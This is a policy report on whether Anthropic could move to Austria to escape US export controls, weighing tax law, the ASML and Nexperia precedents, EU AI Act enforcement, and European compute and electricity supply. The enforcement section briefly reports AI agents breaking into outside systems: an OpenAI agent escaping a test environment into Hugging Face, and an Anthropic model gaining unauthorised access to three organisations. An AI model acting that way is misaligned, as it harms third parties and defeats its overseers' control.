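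American tax law is designed to discourage such moves. Under section 7874 of the tax code, the new foreign parent is still taxed as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it. Anthropic's shareholders would own nearly all of the new parent unless Anthropic merged with a large European company. The main exception applies if at least a quarter of the group's employees, payroll, assets and income are in the new parent's home country. Only that country counts, so staff in Munich and Dublin would not help a parent in Vienna qualify. American shareholders might also owe tax on their gains when they swapped their shares, even though they received no cash. If the American company then transferred its models to the new parent, it could owe tax on their value as well.

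Those costs are large but a determined company could pay them. Moving the weights would be harder. Anthropic could probably send them to Austria freely if there were no order against it, but an order would require it to get an individual licence, and the bureau applies a presumption of denial to applications under the provision that Lutnick used. A shareholder vote takes months and requires public documents. The department wrote its letter within three days of the launch of Fable 5, so it would have plenty of time to write another before the weights left California.

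It is less clear whether the US government could forbid the corporate move itself. No general US law requires a company to get permission before moving its headquarters to a friendly country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies, reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, and the president can block one that threatens national security. But a new parent company owned mostly by American shareholders might not count as foreign in such a review. The president also has emergency economic powers, which Harvard Law Review describes as broader than export controls in some respects because they cover dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. These powers cannot be used to control "informational materials", and lawyers would argue over whether that term covers a model or its answers.

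Redwood Research is more confident that the president could stop Anthropic from leaving. It may be right, but he would hardly need to if the department kept the weights in the United States, because they would stay there even if Anthropic's shareholders moved the head office abroad.

### ASML, a Dutch company under American rules

ASML is the usual example of how far US export controls can reach a European company. It is based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands and is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns on silicon. Although ASML is a Dutch company, not an American one with a European office, the US government has greatly influenced what it sells to China.

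One way the United States can control exports of Dutch chip-making machines is through the American parts in them. Under the ordinary 25% threshold, a Dutch machine with a modest share of American components would be outside US authority. The US Bureau of Industry and Security removed that threshold for certain lithography machines headed for factories that make advanced chips, so any controlled American content brings them under US authority. It also removed the threshold, with some exemptions, for other chip-making equipment that contains a listed American chip and is bound for China or another restricted country.

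The United States also had leverage over ASML through the company's American employees. In October 2022, after the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced new limits on what US persons could do for Chinese chip factories, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. A company can more easily redesign a machine to remove an American part than replace all the Americans who know how to repair the machine.

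So far this supports the sceptics, but in two places the rules do depend on where a company is headquartered or on the law of its home country. The bureau now exempts individual Americans from those chip limits if they work for a company headquartered in the United States or in a listed allied country, and the list includes the Netherlands and Austria. An American engineer can therefore do work for a Dutch company without the licence that the same work would require at a company headquartered in an unlisted country.

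The zero threshold for lithography machines has an exception. The threshold doesn't apply if the country that first exports the machine has put such machines on its own control list. According to a footnote in the regulations, the Netherlands did so on 9 September 2024 and Japan in July 2023. ASML still needs permission for those sales, but from the Dutch government, which got the decision back by agreeing to control the same equipment.

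This precedent is more useful to Austria than trying to escape US controls. If Washington's worry is that a model will reach Chinese military intelligence through an allied country, the EU could offer to guard against that with its own licences for model weights and strict security at data centres. An American government might then choose not to restrict European customers. It would have to trust Europe's controls, though, and the January 2025 list suggests that Washington did not yet trust Austria's as much as Germany's.

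ASML's position also differs from a relocated Anthropic's in two ways. First, the American limits on ASML cover its sales to China and other restricted countries but have not stopped it from selling to Dutch or German customers, while the June order cut off allies and adversaries together. Second, ASML is very hard to replace, and American chipmakers depend on its machines, so Washington has a reason to negotiate. An Anthropic in Vienna would have less bargaining power as long as Americans could buy a comparable model from OpenAI or Google.

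### Would training in Europe weaken the link?

The general objection to Pröll's plan is that US export controls follow the technology, as they did with ASML, so moving a company's seat to Europe would change little beyond its address. Cremean (2026) argues that the provision on emerging technology, one of the two that Lutnick cited, gives US regulators authority to extend export jurisdiction to foreign countries, which is a reason to expect the controls to reach further.

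The best reply is that labs replace their leading models within months, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, and the old weights soon lose most of their commercial value. If a European company trained the next model in Europe, with its own staff, the new weights would not be American. Each later model would depend even less on work done in California, leaving the Commerce Department with less to control.

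This is right about the weights, but Anthropic's researchers would also bring training software, unpublished methods and years of experience. If some of that were controlled American technology and made up more than a quarter of the value of the European software or technology that used it, the result could fall under US rules again. There is no settled way to calculate that share for a language model. A company that had started in Europe from published research would be less exposed to US rules, because published technology is exempt. By this test, Mistral is already less exposed than a relocated Anthropic would be for some years.

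The need for chips would keep either company dependent on the United States for longer. But a ban on chip sales would leave the machines already in Austria running, and would constrain the lab only when it tried to train a larger model.

US export controls may speed up the move to European-trained models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all. If they are right, each repeat of the June order would make European-trained models more attractive and leave the department with less to control. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily benefit, because customers who had been cut off twice might prefer a supplier that never had a US parent company.

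The reply also works only if there is enough time, and there may not be. A lab that moved to Europe would depend on its American weights, and on the US government's tolerance, until it had trained a good replacement. If the government wanted to keep the company, it would be most likely to send another letter during those years.

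## Whether European AI law is more predictable than US policy

Alexander Pröll listed legal certainty first among the things Europe could offer Anthropic. After the June order, few companies would have called US policy predictable, but that does not make EU law any more predictable. The two can be compared on four measures that are fairly easy to check: how often the rules change, how much notice a company gets, whether the authority must state its reasons, and how quickly a court can review the decision.

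If the rules change often, a lab can't plan a product two years ahead. If notice is short, its customers may suddenly lose a service. If authorities don't explain a decision, the lab doesn't know what to fix or contest. And a court victory helps little if it comes after the lab has replaced the model.

### What the AI Act asks of a frontier lab

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products that companies build with them. The model rules, which matter most to a lab, cover general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

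The European Commission's *Article 53*, the legal text as amended in July 2026, gives every maker of such a model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand this to the Commission's AI Office on request;
- explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect copyright owners' refusals to let AI companies use their work;
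- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A lab has more duties if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, security or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025. The lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate an unusually capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

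The lab must then test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the machines that hold it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

These duties are defined in terms that are open to interpretation, such as "adequate" and "state of the art". A voluntary code of practice, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, turns the duties into specific steps. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company to refuse. A lab that doesn't sign must find another way to prove that it complies, and the Commission has said it will ask such labs more questions.

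The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

All of this already applies to a lab in San Francisco, because offering a model to Europeans over the internet counts as placing it on the EU market.

### How the Commission can take a model off the market

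The AI Act gives Brussels its own way to cut Europeans off from a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a lab restrict, withdraw or recall one. The word "request" is milder than the power, because the Commission can fine a lab that refuses. In an ordinary case, the procedure would probably run like this:

1. The AI Office asks the lab for documents and information.
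2. If the answers are not enough, the Commission evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the source code and the weights, and can make the lab switch off any logs of what the evaluators do.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the lab. If the lab offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
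4. The Commission requests a measure, which in the worst case is a withdrawal.
5. If the lab refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and then decides on a fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of access and replies, and also lets the lab's outside lawyers see most of the European Commission's file.

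The lab has rights to reasons and notice that Anthropic lacked in June. Prighter's *Article 94* reproduces a one-sentence provision that gives model makers the protections of an older product safety law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Under that law, the authority must state the "exact grounds" for any measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, the authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond, a period that would have covered most of the June outage.

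But if the Commission sees an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these can keep a model off the market. It needs to find only that the lab appears to have broken the Act. The lab may get its hearing afterwards, and the Commission must then review the measure promptly. The Commission wrote this power into its procedural rules, but neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions it, so a lab might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted.

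That lab would sue in the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, normally within two months. Suing does not suspend the measure. The General Court took 16 months on average to finish a case in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*, 2026). Competition cases took 25 months, and they are probably the closest comparison because the Commission also fines large companies in them. An appeal to the Court of Justice added 15.1 months on average (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026). If the Commission had withdrawn Fable 5 in June 2026, a 25-month case would have ended in July 2028, when hardly anyone would still have wanted the model.

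A lab can ask the General Court to suspend the measure while its case is pending. In 2025 the court closed 39 such applications and granted one, in a dispute over public procurement. It dismissed 28, including the only one about the EU's rules for digital markets and services, and closed the other ten without a ruling on the merits. It also decided 14 requests for a faster procedure and refused 11. Some of those applications were no doubt weak, and a lab that faced losing its main product in Europe might do better. But an applicant usually has to show harm that money can't repair later, and EU judges rarely accept that lost revenue meets that test.

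### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for new models began. Labs had known both dates since 2024. The Commission calls technical talks with labs its AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the office held such talks throughout the year between those dates. But the Commission did not publish the procedural rules for using the powers until 21 July 2026, so the rules took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers did.

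The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and says more than 30 companies received them.

The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents from American labs broke into other organisations' computers over the summer. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" the models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

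In October Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about two incidents, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In one, an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

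A lab could have anticipated each of these steps. Over three months, the Commission moved from talks to questions to further questions, and it gave a public warning. By early December it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. Some critics want it to go faster. Uuk describes an open letter to the European Council in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including by fining labs and removing models from the market. They also complain that the most demanding duties rest on what the labs declare about themselves.

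The Act's scope is less certain. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether it covers the agent incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition excludes models that a lab uses only for research and development before it puts them on the market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment. The courts have not yet ruled on that point, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

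The AI Office also has few staff. Christoph writes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. A short-staffed regulator may follow clear rules and still be hard to predict, because companies can't tell which cases it will have time to pursue.

### What would change in law for a lab that moved

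If Anthropic moved to Vienna, its duties under the AI Act would stay almost exactly the same. The one small saving is that it would no longer need an authorised representative in the EU, which the Act requires of model makers from outside. Its rights would not improve either. A company in San Francisco can already demand reasons from the Commission, see the file and sue in Luxembourg. **Austria can't offer Anthropic the legal certainty of the AI Act, because Anthropic already has it.**

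The company would also keep most of its American legal obligations. US export controls would still apply to any model it had trained in the United States, and federal and state law would still apply to its sales to Americans. The United States would probably still tax it as an American company.

What it would gain is a set of European obligations that come with a seat:

- **Courts.** EU rules let people sue a company where it has its seat, so Austrian courts could hear most civil claims against Anthropic, even over events elsewhere. Claimants and regulators would also find it easier to collect, since more of its assets would be within reach.
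- **Data protection.** The Austrian data protection authority would probably become the company's lead supervisor under EU privacy law.
- **Tax.** Austria taxes company profits at 23%, and an Austrian parent would have to work out with two tax authorities which profits belong where.
- **Employment.** In California an employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason. In Austria staff can elect a works council once there are five of them. The employer must tell the council before a dismissal, and the employee can often contest it in court. On the other hand, Austrian law lets an employer stop well-paid staff from joining a competitor for up to a year, which California forbids.

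These laws are mostly old and stable, which supports Pröll's claim that Europe is predictable. But moving would add to a lab's legal obligations, and a lab that only wanted to sell to Europeans could avoid most of these laws by staying where it is. The legal case for moving therefore rests on escaping US policy decisions, which a lab could not do until it had trained new models in Europe.

### The digital omnibus and late guidance

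The main evidence against the stability of European AI law is that the EU amended the AI Act before much of it had taken effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the digital omnibus, saying that consultations that year had revealed problems in putting the Act into practice.

The biggest change concerned "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies had been preparing to meet those rules by 2 August 2026. The Council gave its final approval to a delay on 29 June, and the EU published the law on 24 July, "at the very last minute" in the words of Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the old deadline. The final dates, several of which appear in AKOS's *Digital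 omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's summary, are:

- **2 December 2026:** new bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. By the same day, AI generators that were on the market before August had to start marking their output in a way machines can read.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned.
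- **2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, a year later than planned.

The delay created a bad incentive, because companies that had prepared on time spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had gambled on one came out ahead. Still, the proposal had been public for eight months, and it mostly gave companies more time. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act and warns companies not to mistake it for a general pause.

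This affected frontier labs less than banks or employers, because the omnibus did not change when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. It did change who supervises a lab's own products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the main changes, and Christoph explains that the office would become the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own model. Anthropic would therefore deal with one authority for both the Claude model and chatbot, rather than with national authorities as well.

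The EU's guidance has also come late, and this did hurt the labs. The code of practice was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as still in draft in late July. The guidelines on telling users that they are dealing with AI were also in draft then, about a week before those rules started to apply.

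National governments were even slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their contact point for enforcing the Act, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These delays, like Austria's failure to set up its AI authority on time, matter little to a frontier lab.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

European governments can also act without warning when they think a technology matters to national security. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a 1952 emergency law that no government had used before. It allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. The government did not announce the order until 12 October, saying that bad management threatened to move important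 technology and production out of Europe.

In early October, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in the company under independent management. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers began to run short of chips. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days, but the court's measures remained in force.

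On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court added measures to shield Nexperia from interference by its owner, Wingtech, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Wingtech must withdraw certain claims from lawsuits in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. It says the ruling has no factual basis and plans to appeal, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Court-appointed officials are now sounding out investors for a stake in Nexperia, possibly a majority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% during the year.

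For an investor, the Nexperia case is worse than the June order in several respects. Anthropic lost the use of two models for 18 days but kept control of the company. Wingtech has been without control of Nexperia for more than a year.

This one case is limited evidence. The minister used a Dutch law, not an EU one, and most Europeans are more suspicious of a Chinese owner than of an American one. The government did give a reason, and independent judges have supervised the company ever since. But the government was worried that valuable technology would leave the country, and a state that had worked hard to attract Anthropic would have the same worry. If Anthropic moved to Vienna, trained its next model there, and then decided after a change of US president to take the weights back to California, Austria might be as unwilling to let them go as the Commerce Department would have been.

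The Nexperia case also shows that the US government may influence a European one. Amsterdam court documents revealed that US officials told Dutch officials in June 2025 that Nexperia's chief executive would almost certainly have to leave for the company to avoid US export restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under US pressure.

### The American record on the same four measures

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so policy depends heavily on the president and changes often. In October 2023 President Biden ordered labs to report safety tests of their largest models to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Biden administration's export rule for model weights, also published that month, lasted four months. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary testing scheme. Ten days later his Commerce Department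 imposed a compulsory restriction, which it lifted later that month.

State law has been steadier. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large labs to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York passed a similar law that applies from January 2027. But neither law is secure, because in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

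How much notice American policy gives AI companies depends on which official acts and under which law. California's law took effect three months after it was signed, and New York's about a year after. The export rule of January 2025 gave most companies 120 days to comply. The June order gave Anthropic no warning.

American agencies usually have to explain their decisions, and judges can overturn arbitrary ones. But Congress exempted export controls from the statute that sets these rules, so Howard Lutnick could cite his legal powers and a general danger without saying what was wrong with Fable 5.

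The export-control exemption also rules out the usual grounds for court review. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the constitution, but no judge is known to have ruled on the June order before it ended. Outside export controls, American courts can temporarily block a government measure within days. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had rulings from two courts about six and seven months after the dispute came to a head, and it lost one of them. Either ruling would probably have taken more than twice as long from the EU courts in Luxembourg.

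Defenders of the American system could add that it requires very little of labs most of the time. Until June 2026, an American company could release a new model without federal permission, and that freedom was fairly predictable. But officials kept strong powers in reserve and had never explained when they would use them on a model.

Congress may narrow that gap. In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Several other proposals on frontier AI were pending in early December, but Congress had passed none of them. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their majorities make a federal law more likely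 in 2027, although Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

Such a law might establish the transparent statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June. It would also change US policy again, and a lab that decided to move to Europe because US policy was unstable in 2026 might arrive after the US had settled its rules.

### Predictable rules can still be a burden

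Companies have often complained less that European law is unpredictable than that it is burdensome. When Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July 2025, it said that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. That month more than 40 European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Act for two years, so opposition was not limited to American companies.

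Two obligations probably burden a lab more than the paperwork does. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, which a lab guards more closely than anything else it owns, and each additional person with access adds risk. A lab must also keep proving that its safeguards are adequate as the state of the art advances. A company could reasonably prefer 18 bad days in one summer to years of meeting these obligations.

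The usual reply is that a business can plan for a known cost by hiring lawyers, setting aside time for testing and including the expense in its prices, whereas no planning would have kept Fable 5 online on the night of 12 June. This argument is persuasive for the ordinary duties, but less so for an urgent interim measure, which a lab could not plan for either.

There is a better reply in Anthropic's case. It signed the code and already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results, so its additional costs are likely to be smaller than Meta's would be. More importantly, it already bears those costs because it sells in Europe. The AI Act might be a reason to stop selling there, but it isn't a reason to avoid Vienna if Anthropic keeps selling in Europe anyway.

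The scores below are judgements based on the record up to early December 2026. They apply to a lab whose model a government wants to restrict, so they give emergency powers more weight than scores for everyday business would. Europe scores higher on three measures, and the United States scores higher on the speed of its courts when the lab is able to use them.

| Measure | European Union | United States |
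|---|---|---|
| How often the rules change | **Fair.** One substantive amendment in two years, which left the main duties for frontier models in place | **Poor.** A new president revoked the main federal order, an export rule for weights lasted four months, and the June order lasted 18 days |
| Notice | **Fair.** Years for the Act itself and normally 10 working days before a measure, but late guidance and an exception for emergencies | **Poor.** Months under state laws, none under the June order |
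| Stated reasons | **Good.** The authority must give exact grounds and explain how to challenge them | **Poor for export controls,** where the government need not explain itself; good for most other decisions |
| Speed of court review | **Poor.** 16 months on average, 25 in competition cases, and one suspension granted in 39 applications | **Fair.** Six to seven months in the Pentagon dispute, but very limited review of export controls |

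## Whether Europe can supply the computing power, electricity, money and staff

Alexander Pröll offered Anthropic capital, but the published passages of his letter do not mention chips, electricity or staff. A lab would need a lot of all three to train its models in Austria, and training in Europe is the surest way to weaken US control over a model.

### What the leading labs already use

AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in equivalents of a common chip, Nvidia's H100. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. An even split of 4 million would give each lab about 1.3 million.

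Single projects are already very large. In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a group of data centres centred on Indiana, with nearly 500,000 of its own chips for Anthropic to use. Each chip is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the project started with the equivalent of roughly 330,000 H100s. The same month, Anthropic announced a deal with Google that would bring it well over a gigawatt of computing capacity in 2026. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor.

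These figures go out of date quickly. One contributor to the forum discussion *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* estimates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems grows about twelvefold every two years. Even at half that pace, a European site planned in 2026 would be well behind the leading American ones when it opened in 2028.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

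The EU's existing programme consists of 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion, according to the EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking through which the EU and member states buy supercomputers. Researchers and companies share these machines. The largest will have up to 25,000 advanced chips. The Council of the EU's draft law, *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), describes that as enough only for "middle-range AI models".

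Austria has one of the EU's 19 AI factories. Vindobona's *Vienna as Europe's AI hub* (2025) puts its budget at €50 million for a supercomputer and five years of operation, plus €30 million for software and services. The supercomputer was due in January 2027, but Invest in Austria's *AI Factory Austria AI:AT strengthens Austria’s AI ecosystem* (2026) now gives the end of 2027. Until then, Austrian companies use other supercomputers, including one in Bologna.

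The EU is trying to build at a larger scale through AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven of them, in two lots. The table shows the minimum sizes in H100 equivalents, from the JU's briefing slides, and the EU funding reported by Verdict.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips per site at first | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips per site after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
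| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven sites reached their minimum size, they would have a total of 600,000 H100 equivalents, which Europe's researchers, public bodies and companies would have to share. Each of the three American labs would have had more than twice that at the end of 2025 under an even split.

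The headline budget for AI gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €10 billion would come from the EU and member states, according to DW (2026). Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at only around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on a budget that starts in 2028 and that governments have yet to agree on.

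The EU will not pay to build AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that public authorities promise in advance to buy computing time once a site is running. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment, and the participating states must buy at least as much as the EU. Private investors have to finance the whole site up front. If the states buy only the minimum, the investors need other customers to cover about two-thirds of the equipment cost.

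In 2025, 76 groups expressed interest in building gigafactories, and the European Commission reported that they expected to buy at least three million chips. But by late October 2026 nobody had submitted a bid, and the deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of failure, since companies often wait until the last days to submit a large bid. Stronger evidence came on 5 November, when the organisers postponed Lot 1 again to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

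At least one serious group has formed to bid for an AI gigafactory. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). The number of bids for Lot 2 is not yet known. EuroHPC JU promises a selection in early 2027 and operation within 18 months (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026), so the first sites would open in the second half of 2028 at best.

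An American lab could probably use a gigafactory without moving to Europe. The tender allows global companies to be anchor customers, the large early buyers whose contracts make a site viable. Open Future notes that the services they run there may be exempt from the tender's sovereignty conditions. Running a gigafactory would be harder for Anthropic, because the 2025 draft law required the lead company to be headquartered in the EU and under EU control. Under the same draft, a company controlled from outside the EU could get some of the EU's reserved computing time only if its home country had an access agreement. Anthropic's Austrian subsidiary might therefore have to pay commercial rates while Mistral used the reserved time.

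### How Vienna dropped out

In June 2025 Chancellor Christian Stocker and Mayor Michael Ludwig signed an application for Vienna to host one of these sites, a centre with more than 100,000 chips whose waste heat would warm homes in the city. At the time, they expected public EU funds to cover up to 35% of an investment of up to €5 billion.

The day after the tender opened, Kurier's *Wien geht bei Europas KI-Gigafabriken leer aus* (2026) reported that Vienna was no longer in contention for an AI gigafactory under the new funding model. Three weeks earlier, a speaker in Austria's parliament had called such a site a "huge magnet" for investment.

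Local politicians blamed each other. Barbara Novak, the Social Democratic vice-mayor, said the EU had replaced support for building infrastructure with a joint purchase of computing power. This made national commitments decisive, and the federal government had not indicated that it would make one, according to APA-OTS's *Herr Nepp, Wien ist nicht Brüssel* (2026). The ÖVP (2026), Pröll's party, which is in opposition at city level, said the city had signed a grand letter of intent but had apparently failed to create the conditions that would have convinced the EU.

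Novak has an obvious interest in blaming someone else, but the list of participating countries supports her. Eighteen member states signed up to the joint purchase, and the alphabetical list in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* begins with Croatia, so Austria did not sign. According to Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026), Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain also backed bids for the largest sites.

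**Austria was not part of Europe's largest joint purchase of AI computing a month after it released a letter offering Anthropic European capital.** It is still considering a smaller or privately financed data centre. The extended deadline for Lot 1 gives other governments time to commit money, but Austria has made no known commitment.

### What Anthropic's training figures change

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This gives some support to the view that Europe's computers are big enough.

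An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision labs commonly use for training, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 25,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about 116 days. By this rough estimate, one of the EU's largest AI factories could train a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's 2026 releases in under four months, if it were used for nothing else. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need about a month.

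The description of AI factories as good only for "middle-range" models looks too pessimistic, though it still fits Austria's own machine. If each chip costs €40,000 to €50,000, including its share of the building and equipment, as the Commission's gigafactory estimates imply, Austria's €50 million would buy about a thousand chips at most, and they would need around eight years.

Kaplan's figure covers only the training of the finished model. The lab also needs chips for the many experiments it runs beforehand, most of which never become products, and for answering customers' questions afterwards. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models took more than 10^26 operations to train.

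He attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms, which supports Pröll's case. If Anthropic can train a leading model with relatively little computing power because it has methods that others lack, a European newcomer with the same chips would get a worse model. Europe would then gain more from attracting Anthropic's researchers than from buying another 100,000 chips.

### One gigawatt in Austria

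A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. Austria consumes roughly 70 terawatt-hours a year, so one such site would add about an eighth to national demand. That is the annual consumption of 2.5 million households using 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. Austria would need the annual output of more than four power stations the size of Altenwörth, its largest on the Danube, to supply the site.

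Hydropower makes Austria's electricity unusually clean, but rivers carry less water in winter, when Austria often imports power. A data centre uses about as much power in January as in June, so gas plants or imports would have to meet part of its winter demand unless Austria also built wind farms and storage.

A lab that can afford to build a one-gigawatt site can probably afford Austrian electricity. At an illustrative €90 per megawatt-hour, the site's annual electricity bill would be almost €790 million, and every €10 on the price adds €88 million. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times American electricity prices, so running the same site in Texas might cost around €400 million to €500 million a year less. The site itself would cost much more than the electricity. One gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts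 each including cooling and networks. At the gigafactory cost per chip, the site would cost around €30 billion, as much as the EU's entire programme for seven sites, or €6 billion a year over five years.

Getting a grid connection could be harder. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs, such as Frankfurt and Dublin, waited seven to ten years on average for one. Vienna is a smaller market and might be quicker, but supplying a gigawatt would probably require new high-voltage lines. Austria's 380-kilovolt Salzburg line took more than 12 years from the permit application in 2012 to operation in 2025. The Commission's draft cloud law would speed up permits for data centres in special zones, but that would help little if they still had to wait for a power line.

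Large projects are possible in Austria. In July, a Kurier headline announced plans for another giant data centre like the one in Upper Austria, this time in the east of the country. The article's web address indicates that it may be a project in Burgenland by Google, an American company that did not need an invitation to the EU.

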